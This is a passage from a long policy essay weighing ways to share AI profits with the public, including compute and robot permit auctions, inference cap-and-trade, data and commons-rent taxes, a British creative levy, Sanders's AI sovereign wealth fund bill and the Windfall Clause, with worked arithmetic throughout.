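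The $200,000 price is also uncertain. A robot working around the clock puts in about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. If it replaced four people who each earned $50,000 a year, the saved wages would cover its permit in about a year, apart from running costs, which makes the price look low. But 80 million such robots could work as many hours as 320 million people, about twice the American workforce. Wages for the jobs they could do would fall, and so would the amount anyone would pay for another robot. Nobody can determine the price in advance, which is a reason to use an auction, but a government shouldn't promise a fixed dividend before holding one.

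The threat meant to make the agreement last would reduce the permit price further. Under Plan A, the United States and China can each destroy the other's compute if the deal breaks down, and Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed in that event. Suppose a chip will earn about $12,500 a year for five years and investors expect an 8% return, which makes the chip worth about $50,000. If investors see a 10% chance each year that the agreement fails and the chip is destroyed, it is worth only about $37,500 to them, and the permit price falls from $20,000 to about $7,500. The dividend would therefore be much smaller if bidders doubted the deal, even if the deal held.

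Bidders would also want to know what they could do with their chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, with plenty of detail on making compute visible and on destroying it but almost none on how governments would decide which uses to permit. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let nations handle problems case by case. This might be sensible diplomacy, since a detailed treaty could take years to negotiate, but a company would bid less for a permit if a government might later forbid the most profitable use of the chip. Larsen says the authors are especially uncertain about American governance in the scenario, and that would include who controls the dividend. Friedman's point about Congress applies here too, because as in Alaska, legislators could keep the auctions and spend the proceeds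 on something else.

### A capital tax paid in advance

Growiec and colleagues include state-issued permits for compute and robots in their survey of policies for an economy transformed by AI. In their framework, a permit works like a capital tax paid in advance. If a chip lasts five years and investors expect 8% a year, a $20,000 permit costs the owner the same as a tax of about $5,000 a year. Equal dividends funded by either would reduce inequality in the same way, and the reduction would last because both charges fall on the owners of hardware.

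A company that must hold a permit before it can switch on a chip can't avoid the charge by moving its profits to a tax haven or misstating the value of its capital. However, the buyer carries all the risk that the chip will earn less than expected. An income tax would fall with the chip's earnings, but the company has already paid for the permit. Cautious bidders will therefore offer less, and small companies may struggle to raise the cash.

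The timing causes a larger problem if each chip or robot needs only one permit. Revenue then depends on how many new machines companies buy, while the owners' income depends on how many they have. Suppose the cap reaches 80 million robots and stays there, and each robot lasts eight years. Companies would need permits for only 10 million replacements a year. At $200,000 each, these would raise $2 trillion, or about $7,400 per adult, even though the owners would earn as much as before. Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income paid for by a capital tax must rise with income from capital. Permit revenue could do this if companies had to rent permits every year.

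Growiec and colleagues also write that a world where machines could do all the work would need a globally administered basic income. Plan A's payments abroad are a small step towards that, but in 2032 an American adult receives 37 times as much as an adult in a poor country that hosts few of the chips or robots.

### Permits that pay no dividend

Tradable permits don't have to raise money for the public. In January 2026 Bornstein and Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade system for AI that would reward efficient companies by letting them sell the allowances they didn't need. They argue that companies find it easier to use more computation than to use it well, and that this increases emissions and leaves universities and small companies unable to compete.

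The cap covers only inference, according to Paper Notes' *AI Cap-and-Trade*. Companies receive allowances based partly on a benchmark, and can buy, sell or store them. Suppose two companies do the same amount of work for their customers, but one uses 80 units of computation and the other 120. Under the benchmark, each receives free allowances for 90 units, so together they must cut their use from 200 to 180. The efficient company cuts to 75 and sells its 15 spare allowances to the other, which cuts to 105. If each allowance costs $1 million, the less efficient company pays the other $15 million, and none of it goes to the public.

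Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company that maximises its profit would use strictly less computation under this system than without it. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let B(x) be the benefit to a company of using x units, and let c be the cost of each unit. Without the cap, the company keeps adding units until the benefit of one more, B′(x), equals c. Now give it A free allowances that trade at price p. Its profit is

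B(x) − c × x − p × (x − A)

and it stops when B′(x) = c + p. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the company stops sooner. Even a company with spare allowances will cut back, because every unit it uses is one it can't sell.

The proof shows the direction of the effect, but not that the cut is worth its cost. Emissions might not fall as much as computation, since they depend on where the electricity comes from. A cap on inference alone could also make training relatively cheaper, which is the opposite of Plan A's aim. Companies would have a reason to describe customer-facing work as training, the reverse of the relabelling that a training levy would encourage.

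The free allowances, A, don't appear in the condition c + p. Whether a company gets 90 units free or buys them all, it faces the same price for the next unit and makes the same choice, as long as it can afford to stay in business. A government could therefore auction the allowances and get the same cut in computation. In the example, auctioning all 180 units would raise $180 million for a dividend, though the small companies and universities that Bornstein and Bedi want to help would have to pay for their share.

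## Charging AI developers for shared knowledge

A permit auction can create and collect a scarcity rent, but that alone is no reason to think the public deserves the money more than the companies that built the chips. A common answer is that everyone helped build the models. Developers train them on encyclopedias, forum posts, photographs, computer code and scientific papers, and most of the people who made these things have received nothing. On this view, human knowledge is a commons, and AI developers owe the public for using it, much as a coal company would owe Barnes's trust for using the sky.

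### From personal data to "our data"

The argument predates today's chatbots. In 2019 California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a "data dividend" that would give people a share of the wealth companies make from their personal data. An independent group of researchers turned this into a plan in the California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) and the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* (2021).

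The group argued that data gets its value from being combined, so a dividend should treat it as "our data" and not "my data". Paying each person for the value their own data adds would not work. Suppose a model worth $10 billion learned from a billion people, and each tenfold increase in contributors adds the same amount to its value. Removing one person's data would then lower the value by about 48 cents. Paying everyone that amount would cost less than $500 million, and no individual would have a claim to the remaining $9.5 billion. If the value grew faster than the number of contributors, the same rule would pay out more than the model is worth.

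The group therefore proposed a tax on "data dependence". Companies that held data on more Californians would fall into higher brackets, and each company would pay tax on the revenue it earned in the state. The group chose revenue because many data companies earn little profit while they expand. The money would go to public services such as education and to savings accounts that the state would open for children at birth. The group considered equal cash payments, Barnes's preferred form, but did not recommend them.

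The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers As the Ones Who Pay* criticizes both the tax and its supporters' comparison with Alaska. Its prediction that consumers would pay is plausible, because a charge that rises with the number of users adds to the cost of serving each one. Companies usually pass such costs on, which Alaska's oil producers can't easily do.

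Counting users also stopped making sense once companies began training on public text. A developer that sells its model to a few thousand businesses may have trained it on the same web pages as a developer with a billion users.

### A tax on unexplained capability

In June 2026 Nick Vincent, who co-wrote the 2021 report, proposed a replacement called the "presumptive commons-rent tax". He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had cited the same collective knowledge to justify a plan for public shares in AI companies.

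The law would presume that any AI system that is very capable and makes money gets a good part of its value from common data, because nobody yet knows how to build such a system without it. Vincent suggests starting at 50% but admits that the figure is a placeholder. A system that earned $10 billion a year in rent would start with a taxable base of $5 billion. If the company could show that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or otherwise properly governed sources, the base would fall to $2.5 billion. The presumed share would be higher for stronger models, so their owners would have more to disprove.

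To get the reduction, a company would list its datasets, label how it acquired each one and supply proof, such as a contract. It would also document how much it used each dataset and at what stage of training. It would run experiments to show which datasets mattered, for example by training a model without one of them and testing what the model could no longer do. Repeating a frontier training run for each dataset would be far too expensive, so companies would presumably use small models and extrapolate. Independent auditors would review the evidence, tax authorities would set the rules, and courts would settle disputes. Data generated by another model would be subject to the same obligations as that model, which addresses distillation, at least in theory. The tax would apply where a company earns its revenue, so training abroad would not avoid it.

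Vincent would put the money in national funds, or ideally in a single global one, rather than pay people according to what each contributed. This is consistent with asking companies to trace abilities to data, because the two tasks differ in scale. An experiment can show roughly what a model loses without Wikipedia, but no experiment could isolate the effect of one Wikipedia editor.

Vincent leaves the tax rate open. At 50%, the company in his example would owe $2.5 billion, and documenting half its data would save it $1.25 billion. It would therefore pay up to $1.25 billion for licences and audits, and publishers would know this when they set their prices. Much of the saving would go to higher licence fees, and a company that documented all its data would owe the public nothing. Vincent would count that as a success because creators would be paid through a market, but the tax would then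 fail to fund a dividend.

*Defining the goal of a data tax* distinguishes two kinds of data tax. One is meant to reduce harm, so it succeeds when people stop paying it. The other updates the tax system to reach new sources of value, so it needs a base that lasts. Vincent's tax is justified as a way to reach new value, but a company can escape it, which would be a success only if the tax were meant to reduce harm.

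The tax would also raise little at present, because it falls on rent, and Anthropic and OpenAI seem to earn little of it, judging by their recent losses. If AI systems one day earned their owners $100 billion a year in rent, a 50% presumption and a 50% rate would raise $25 billion before reductions, or about $93 for each American adult.

### A trust for creators

Three researchers at the University of Southampton propose paying a much narrower group. In *Creative Sovereignty as National Security*, Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine (2026) want British law to treat commercial AI training on copyrighted work as infringement unless the developer has a licence. A developer could negotiate with rightsholders or pay a "creative sovereignty levy", which would not apply to works it had licensed directly.

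A developer would pay the levy once for each major training event, meaning any training or fine-tuning that materially improves a model's abilities or commercial performance, and again for heavy commercial inference, according to the volume or revenue of the output. In the proposal's example, a company trains a music generator on recordings that include British ones and pays a charge based on the size of the run. Six months later it fine-tunes the model on recent British releases and pays again. Once it sells subscriptions, it also pays as customers generate tracks. Charging for both training and inference reduces the incentive to relabel one as the other.

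Javanshir and colleagues would enforce the scheme through access to the British market, so it would not matter where the training took place. That gives Britain some leverage over American companies, but if the charge were too high, developers could keep their newest models out of the country. The part of the charge tied to inference would probably fall on British subscribers, so the scheme might largely move money from British users of AI to British artists.

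An independent trust would collect and distribute the money, and a separate body would check the developers' disclosures. The trustees could pay individual rightsholders, as music royalty societies do, or fund venues, training and other support for creative work. Some trustee seats would go to smaller creators to keep big publishers and record labels from controlling the board.

| Proposal | Basis of the charge | Who receives the money |
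|---|---|---|
| Sky Trust | Carbon in fuel | Every citizen, equally |
| California data dividend | Revenue, at a rate that rises with the number of users | Public services and children's savings accounts |
| Commons-rent tax | Rent, less a reduction for documented data | National funds or a global one |
| Southampton levy | Size of training events, then volume or revenue of output | Rightsholders and Britain's creative industries |

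Barnes and the Southampton researchers both rely on trustees with binding duties, but to different beneficiaries. Barnes's beneficiaries are all living citizens and future generations, so someone who has never written anything gets the same payment as a novelist. The Southampton trust serves rightsholders and creative workers, two groups that only partly overlap. A record company, for example, may own a song whose writer sold the rights. An American novelist whose book is in the training data is a rightsholder but not a British creator, and the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally requires countries to protect foreign authors as they protect their own. Javanshir and colleagues say payments must respect such treaties, which may lead the trustees to fund venues and education instead of paying individual royalties.

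### Does the argument hold?

Barnes himself wanted as few tolls as possible on ideas and culture, because copying a book leaves the book intact, whereas carbon dioxide fills up the atmosphere. Vincent's tax would conflict with that principle in one respect. A developer could lower its tax bill by replacing free encyclopedia articles with similar ones from a paid archive, although society would gain nothing from the switch.

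Supporters have two decent replies. The first is that the stock of knowledge needs constant renewal, and models may make it harder for people to renew it. If readers ask a chatbot instead of visiting a website, the site loses advertising, donations and new volunteers, and later models have less fresh material to learn from. This is a better argument for paying those who produce knowledge, as the Southampton trust would, than for paying everyone a dividend. The second reply is that a charge need not depend on scarcity, as Barnes's proposed charge on listed companies did not. But that reasoning applies to everyone who benefits from public knowledge, including drug makers, banks and universities, so it gives no reason to single out AI.

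A harder objection is that Vincent's presumption treats a share of the *value* as if it were the same share of the *rent*. Every developer can read the same public web pages, so those pages can't explain why one earns more than another. When competitors all get an input for free, competition tends to pass the benefit on to customers, and the rent goes to whoever owns something scarce, which in 2026 mostly means chips and memory. Even the share of value has no correct figure. A model is worthless without data and also without compute, so one could credit either input with all $10 billion in his example. Half is a political choice, though perhaps a reasonable one. If the public had jointly owned all that text and could have refused its use, it could have bargained for a large part of the gains, but it had no such power, and developers already have their copies.

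The contributors are also spread across the world. Sharing Vincent's entire $5 billion base among American adults would give them about $18.50 each, but sharing it among everyone alive would give each person about 60 cents. A national dividend would pay Americans for work by Indian programmers and Brazilian forum users. Vincent recognizes this and suggests that national funds could collect the money and set aside some for global public goods under a treaty. If countries charged for AI revenue earned within their borders, each would collect something, but poor countries would collect less.

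Shared knowledge does favour equal payments in one respect, because much of it comes from people who died long ago, and nobody alive can claim to have contributed more to arithmetic or the English language than anyone else. Barnes's idea of an inheritance that belongs to everyone fits this better than paying by contribution. The choice of payment has other effects too. Lamchek (2025), in *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy*, argues that the overall impact of a data tax depends on what it pays for, since the benefits could entrench harmful business practices or challenge them. A cheque that grew with the AI companies' use of data would give its recipients a reason to want the companies to use more.

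### Who owns the training data?

American law has a tradition of holding some property in trust for the public, and Huq (2021) argues in *The Public Trust in Data* that the usual reasons for doing so extend to personal data. But models learn mostly from published writing, images and code, and copyright law already gives much of this to private owners. Facts, ideas and works whose copyright has expired belong to nobody, and they make up much of what is most plausibly common.

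Even those owners may have no right to payment for AI training. American law allows *fair use* of copyrighted work without permission, and whether a use is fair depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Courts have ruled both ways. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was lawful but that downloading millions of them from pirate sites was not. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, in a case with no evidence of market harm in the record, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

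In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled the other way, against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search engine. Ross had trained it on about 25,000 memos whose questions drew on the headnotes (short summaries of legal points) in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross aspired to be a direct competitor and used the material for a very similar purpose. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because Ross's search engine returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new.

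The trial judge in that case had held that harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The ruling matters for a right to payment, but its reasoning is somewhat circular, because companies have a reason to buy training licences only if the law might not let them train for free. The same dispute is now central to a group of cases against OpenAI in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that robust licensing markets already exist. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), which presents the technology industry's side, argues that training is fair use. American courts had not settled the question as of early November, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

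Neither outcome would create a public dividend. If the developers win, nobody has a legal claim to payment for training, and Congress would have to create one. If they lose, the money goes to the owners of particular works. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books distributes money in a similar way. The company will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Divided among all American adults, the same sum would be a single payment of about $5.50 each. Licensing deals also tend to favour whoever controls a large collection, and a forum can sell its users' posts without paying them.

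### Would a right to payment justify a charge on compute?

Compute is a poor measure of how much knowledge a developer has used. The main stage of training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Meta trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on roughly the same 15 trillion tokens. By that rule, the smaller model took about 7×10^23 FLOP and the larger about 3.6×10^25, so a levy per FLOP would charge about 50 times as much for the larger model for using roughly the same text.

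Compute can also be a poor measure of how much shared knowledge a developer uses. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and little or no new human writing. Experiments that never lead to a product also use compute, and may reuse the same data many times. Distillation, by contrast, can pass on much of what a stronger model learned while using very little compute. Vincent deliberately avoids taxing compute, partly because of economists' objections to it. Javanshir and colleagues use it, but only as one sign of the size of a training event, along with dataset size and the model's abilities.

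A rough measure can be acceptable when the right to compensation is clear. Many European countries add a small charge to the price of phones, discs and memory cards to compensate copyright owners for home copying. The charge often depends on storage capacity, though nobody knows what each buyer will copy. Lawmakers first decided that copyright owners deserved compensation, then looked for something easy to charge. The United States has not yet made that first decision for AI. If Congress did, a percentage of AI revenue would track the value of the knowledge more closely than a charge on FLOP, and copyright owners would have the first claim to the money.

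## Public shares and profit pledges instead of levies

Charges on compute, revenue or data capture AI profits only indirectly. The government could instead own part of the companies, or the companies could pledge in advance to share any enormous profits. Neither approach requires deciding what counts as training.

### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would treat AI as a public resource and give the public half of the industry. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. These businesses include AI data centres, the chips and networking equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this training threshold every year as methods improve. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils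 AI "tax" plan* notes that this list covers Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, though Congress has no obvious way to make South Korea's SK hynix issue shares to the US Treasury.

A company would pay the tax once, in new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing shareholder's stake. The new shares would come in the same classes as the old ones, so at companies like Meta, whose founder holds shares with ten votes each, the public would get half the votes as well as half the value. Whenever a company later issued shares, even to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

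Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split. Amazon, for example, would have to separate its retail business from its AI data centres, and the retail business couldn't keep a stake in Anthropic. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon blurred. Moving abroad wouldn't help much, because a relocated company would usually still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it.

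Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could serve, and commissioners couldn't work for one until five years after leaving.

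The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors could pursue these goals at the expense of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder proposal but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

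The commission's goals do not include paying people a good dividend. Barnes's trustees would have had a legal duty to distribute the income equally, but under the bill Congress would decide each year what to do with it. The bill authorises yearly spending of 5% of the fund's average market value, after running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment "in such manner as Congress may provide". Alaska's legislature has the same freedom and used it to cut the dividend.

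Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Would it pay $1,000 a person?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which Columbia Gorge News calculates is about $1,045 a person.

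Finding the cash would be difficult because the bill rules out any payout that would require selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable yet. To send the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same amount. That is 5% of the companies' value, whereas large American companies pay out a little over 1% of theirs on average.

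| Dividends as a share of company value | Fund receives | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $206 |
| 2% | $140 billion | $412 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Technology companies often return money to shareholders by buying back shares instead of paying dividends. Buybacks would raise the fund's stake but give it no cash unless it sold shares. If a company had 100 million private shares and 100 million public ones, and bought back 20 million private shares, the public would own 56%. The commission could push for bigger dividends, but $700 billion is nearly as much as the largest cloud companies are investing this year, so dividends on that scale would have to come partly out of spending on new data centres.

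The $7 trillion is uncertain too. It is based on share prices from before the law, and investors would pay less for companies whose directors could put jobs ahead of profit. If values fell by a fifth, even a full 5% payout would come to about $820. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have invested no money to lose, but the public would own half of each company and would bear half of any fall in its value.

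The money would come from existing shareholders, some of whom are ordinary savers. About a third of an S&P 500 index fund is in seven large technology companies. If AI businesses made up half of those companies' value, someone with $50,000 in such a fund would lose about $4,200, and at a dividend yield of 1% the public payments would take 20 years to make up for it. Most Americans own far less stock than that. The richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares, so most people would gain even from a small dividend.

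Even the full $350 billion would be small compared with what workers might lose to AI. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so the fund could replace about 3% of their pay.

### Why shares follow profits

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on training. A 10% levy costs it $2 billion whether it makes $60 billion in profit or none. If the public instead owns 10% of the company, it has a claim on $6 billion in the good year and nothing in the bad one. That claim doesn't shrink when training becomes more efficient, or when the developer distills another company's model or moves its training to Brazil. The shares also gain value when investors merely expect profits, although the public can't spend that gain without selling.

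Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, argued for a tax paid in shares before Sanders did. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, says the bill is based on their work and quotes their reasons. The public would get something back for its data, and the government would have new revenue if wage taxes collapsed just as people needed more help. Because the Treasury would hold the same shares as other shareholders, a company could "no longer" tell its shareholders that it made a fortune and the tax authorities that it made nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the arrangement to public pension funds, which already own large parts of private companies. Unlike the Trump administration's purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel, they say, their tax would cost the government nothing and Congress would have to vote for it.

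The economist Dean Baker suggested an older version, replacing the corporate tax with a public shareholding of the same percentage. The government already takes 21% of profits and lets companies deduct losses from later taxable profits, so it is something like a 21% partner.

But the bill's version has a serious flaw in how it treats new shares. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $9 billion, and the company sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The bill would require it to give the fund the same number of shares for free. If the data centre is worth the $1 billion it cost, the company is now worth $10 billion. The fund has $5 billion, the new investors have $1 billion and the original private owners have $4 billion, down from $4.5 billion. The original owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $2 billion.

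If the company borrowed the $1 billion, the data centre would need to be worth only $1 billion, because the fund would share the cost of repaying the loan. Companies would therefore borrow where they could. Microsoft can do this easily, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on selling shares. The government could fix the problem by paying for its half of any new shares, though it would need cash to do so.

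The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem for startups. The owners of a company worth $5 billion would lose $2.5 billion as soon as its AI sales went from $199 million to $201 million. Many startups would stop growing for a while or sell to a company that had already paid.

### The case against public ownership

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, sympathises with the idea of public ownership but finds three problems with Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal. AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money, and eventually it would have none left. It could take more shares every year instead, but this would be strange in years without profits and could wipe out the private owners. The bill bans forced sales, which protects the fund from running out but makes the $1,000 less likely.

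The second problem is political. Shareholders aren't generally liable for what a company does, but a government, unlike a pension fund, has to win elections. Voters may blame it if it owned half of an AI company and failed to stop the company from causing a disaster.

Avi-Yonah's third objection is that Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal would give the public too little control. He thinks regulation is the main reason for such a tax, and wants the government to hold a "golden share", a single share with special veto powers like the one it holds in US Steel. He suggests that AI may even need price controls and supervision like those the United States once applied to public utilities. This objection is much weaker against the Sanders bill, which would give the public half the votes.

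Critics of state ownership worry instead that the government would have too much control and use it badly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The bill tries to keep politics out by protecting commissioners from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protections for other agencies in recent years. If a president could replace the commissioners at will, the White House would control half the votes at every large AI company.

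#### Expropriation

Taking half of a company without paying for it looks like expropriation. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a tax normally doesn't count as a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. Shareholders would surely cite that case. Supporters could answer that the raisin rule wasn't a tax, and that existing shareholders would keep all their shares.

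The other constitutional problem is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax, except one on income, among the states by population. That is probably why the bill calls its charge an excise tax on AI activity. If courts decided it was really a tax on owning shares, Mississippi, with just under 1% of the population, would have to supply about $60 billion of the $7 trillion, however few AI companies it has. In *Moore v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court upheld a tax on foreign companies' undistributed profits and left open whether Congress could tax holdings of property.

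A levy on compute has none of these legal problems. It can also start at a low rate and rise, whereas investors who had lost half their shares once would reasonably expect it to happen again.

#### Regulating your own company

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money if its restrictions lower their value. If a safety rule delayed new models and lowered the companies' value by 2%, the fund would lose $140 billion and the 5% payout would fall by about $21 a person. The loss per person is small, but opponents of the rule would quote the $140 billion. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* adds that these would be the first federal stakes in an industry's dominant firms, and predicts that they would distort competition.

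Prospect cites Norway as a warning. Its oil fund manages more than $2 trillion, and the country still issues drilling licences in the Arctic despite its strong environmental record. Norway's case differs somewhat, because its fund invests abroad in thousands of companies and the incentive to drill comes from the oil revenue. A fund that held only AI companies would have a stronger interest in their success. As a safeguard, the bill includes public safety among the commission's goals, but those goals wouldn't apply to the members of Congress who set the dividend.

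### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI prefers voluntary contributions to compulsory ones. According to Quartz, Altman first suggested to the Trump administration in 2025 that AI companies donate shares to a public fund, which would pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, calls this a Public Wealth Fund and says it should give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth.

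By July OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Altman has suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that a year would give each American about $7. If the four companies' stakes together came to $400 billion, the payment would be about $59. Giving up 5% would be a small price for protection from regulation, which Prospect suspects is part of Altman's motive. As Axios notes, the government would then have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

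Trump told reporters in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI, and said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). But Trump wants the stakes to be voluntary. Vice President JD Vance said that the president preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Barnes used nearly the same word for his dividends, but Vance seems to mean ownership without cash payments. The administration has already taken stakes in Intel and several mining companies, and in May 2026 it announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum-computing firms, but none of these pays citizens a dividend.

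Advisers disagreed about where AI shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund, that Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly, and that the administration's crackdown on Anthropic's latest models might complicate the talks. No leading developer appears to have handed over shares since then. Sacks had worried that a later government would use the stakes for its own goals, and by October progressive Democrats were considering how they might do so after the 2028 election, according to Mueller (2026), *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*.

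### Paying out or saving

Whether the money comes from shares or a levy, someone has to decide how much to pay out now and how much to save. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, compared paying out with saving in a computer model of a country that imports its AI, with Britain as the example. The model follows 2,000 people for 600 periods. A foreign AI company earns a rent of about 13% of national output and takes it out of the country as a licence fee. If nobody taxes the rent, the company uses it to buy up domestic businesses.

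| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government's net worth, multiple of output | Wealth inequality (Gini) | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 0% | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue, saved | 3.7% | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out equally | 4.0% | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |

The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same wealth, to 1, where one person has it all. Paying the money out reduces inequality somewhat more, while saving it triples the government's net worth. Wossnig treats the choice as political but leans towards saving, partly because a public fund would keep more of the economy domestically owned. In the table, however, foreigners own less under the policy that pays out.

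But the two policies use different taxes at different rates, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from paying the money out. Wossnig also tried a single tax on foreign owners' profits, with the money either paid out or kept, and the choice barely mattered. That tax raised less than 1% of output, so this is a weak test too. A better experiment would raise 4% of output from one tax and change only whether the money is paid out or kept.

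In an earlier version of the model, a 2% wealth tax that partly transferred shares to the state reduced the Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15. Wossnig calls this an upper bound, because the state receives the shares at book value and share prices don't react. In another run, the state owned shares and paid everyone a basic income but taxed incomes at only 15%, and its debts grew without limit. Owning shares didn't cover the cost of the basic income, and Sanders's fund could have the same problem.

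Which tax works also depends on where an AI company's owners live. A wealth tax can capture the gains of owners who live in the country, but a country that imports AI can't tax shares held in San Francisco. It has to tax AI sales or licence fees instead. The bill's approach is therefore open to the United States, perhaps China, and hardly any other country.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed the Windfall Clause as a way to share AI profits with the whole world. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. Companies would sign long before anyone knew who would make the breakthrough, when the promise would seem to cost little.

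The threshold depends on the size of the world economy. In an illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion a year. Nvidia's operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year, so it would owe about $1.9 billion, or 23 cents per person worldwide. A company with ten times Nvidia's profit, about $3 trillion, would owe roughly $371 billion.

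No leading developer appears to have signed the pledge. Signing would cost almost nothing now, since OpenAI and Anthropic are far below the threshold, but directors may worry about being the only ones to sign. A company that signed would find it slightly harder to raise money than its rivals, because its investors would give up part of the profits in the best outcome.

#### How binding is a pledge?

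A contract with a charity could make the clause legally enforceable, but shareholders might challenge the payments. Delaware, where most large American companies register, allows reasonable corporate gifts. In 1969 a Delaware court took the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts as a helpful guide to what is reasonable, and that limit is now 10% of taxable income. The $371 billion in the example would be about 12% of profits, so it might survive a challenge, but giving away half of every additional dollar would be harder to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that directors could defend signing the clause as a sound business decision, because it would bring goodwill at a small expected cost.

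The company could also avoid the payment by moving its most profitable work to an affiliate that had never signed, or by raising its managers' pay to reduce its profits. The charity holding the contract would need access to the company's accounts, and enough money to sue one of the richest companies in history.

The nearest real example is OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit now benefits if OpenAI does fairly well, but has given up most of its claim on an enormous windfall, which the cap was meant to secure.

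Outside enforcement made some difference. OpenAI had planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. Barnes counted on the same officials to protect his trust. They could defend an existing nonprofit, but they have no power over a company that only hints at future giving.

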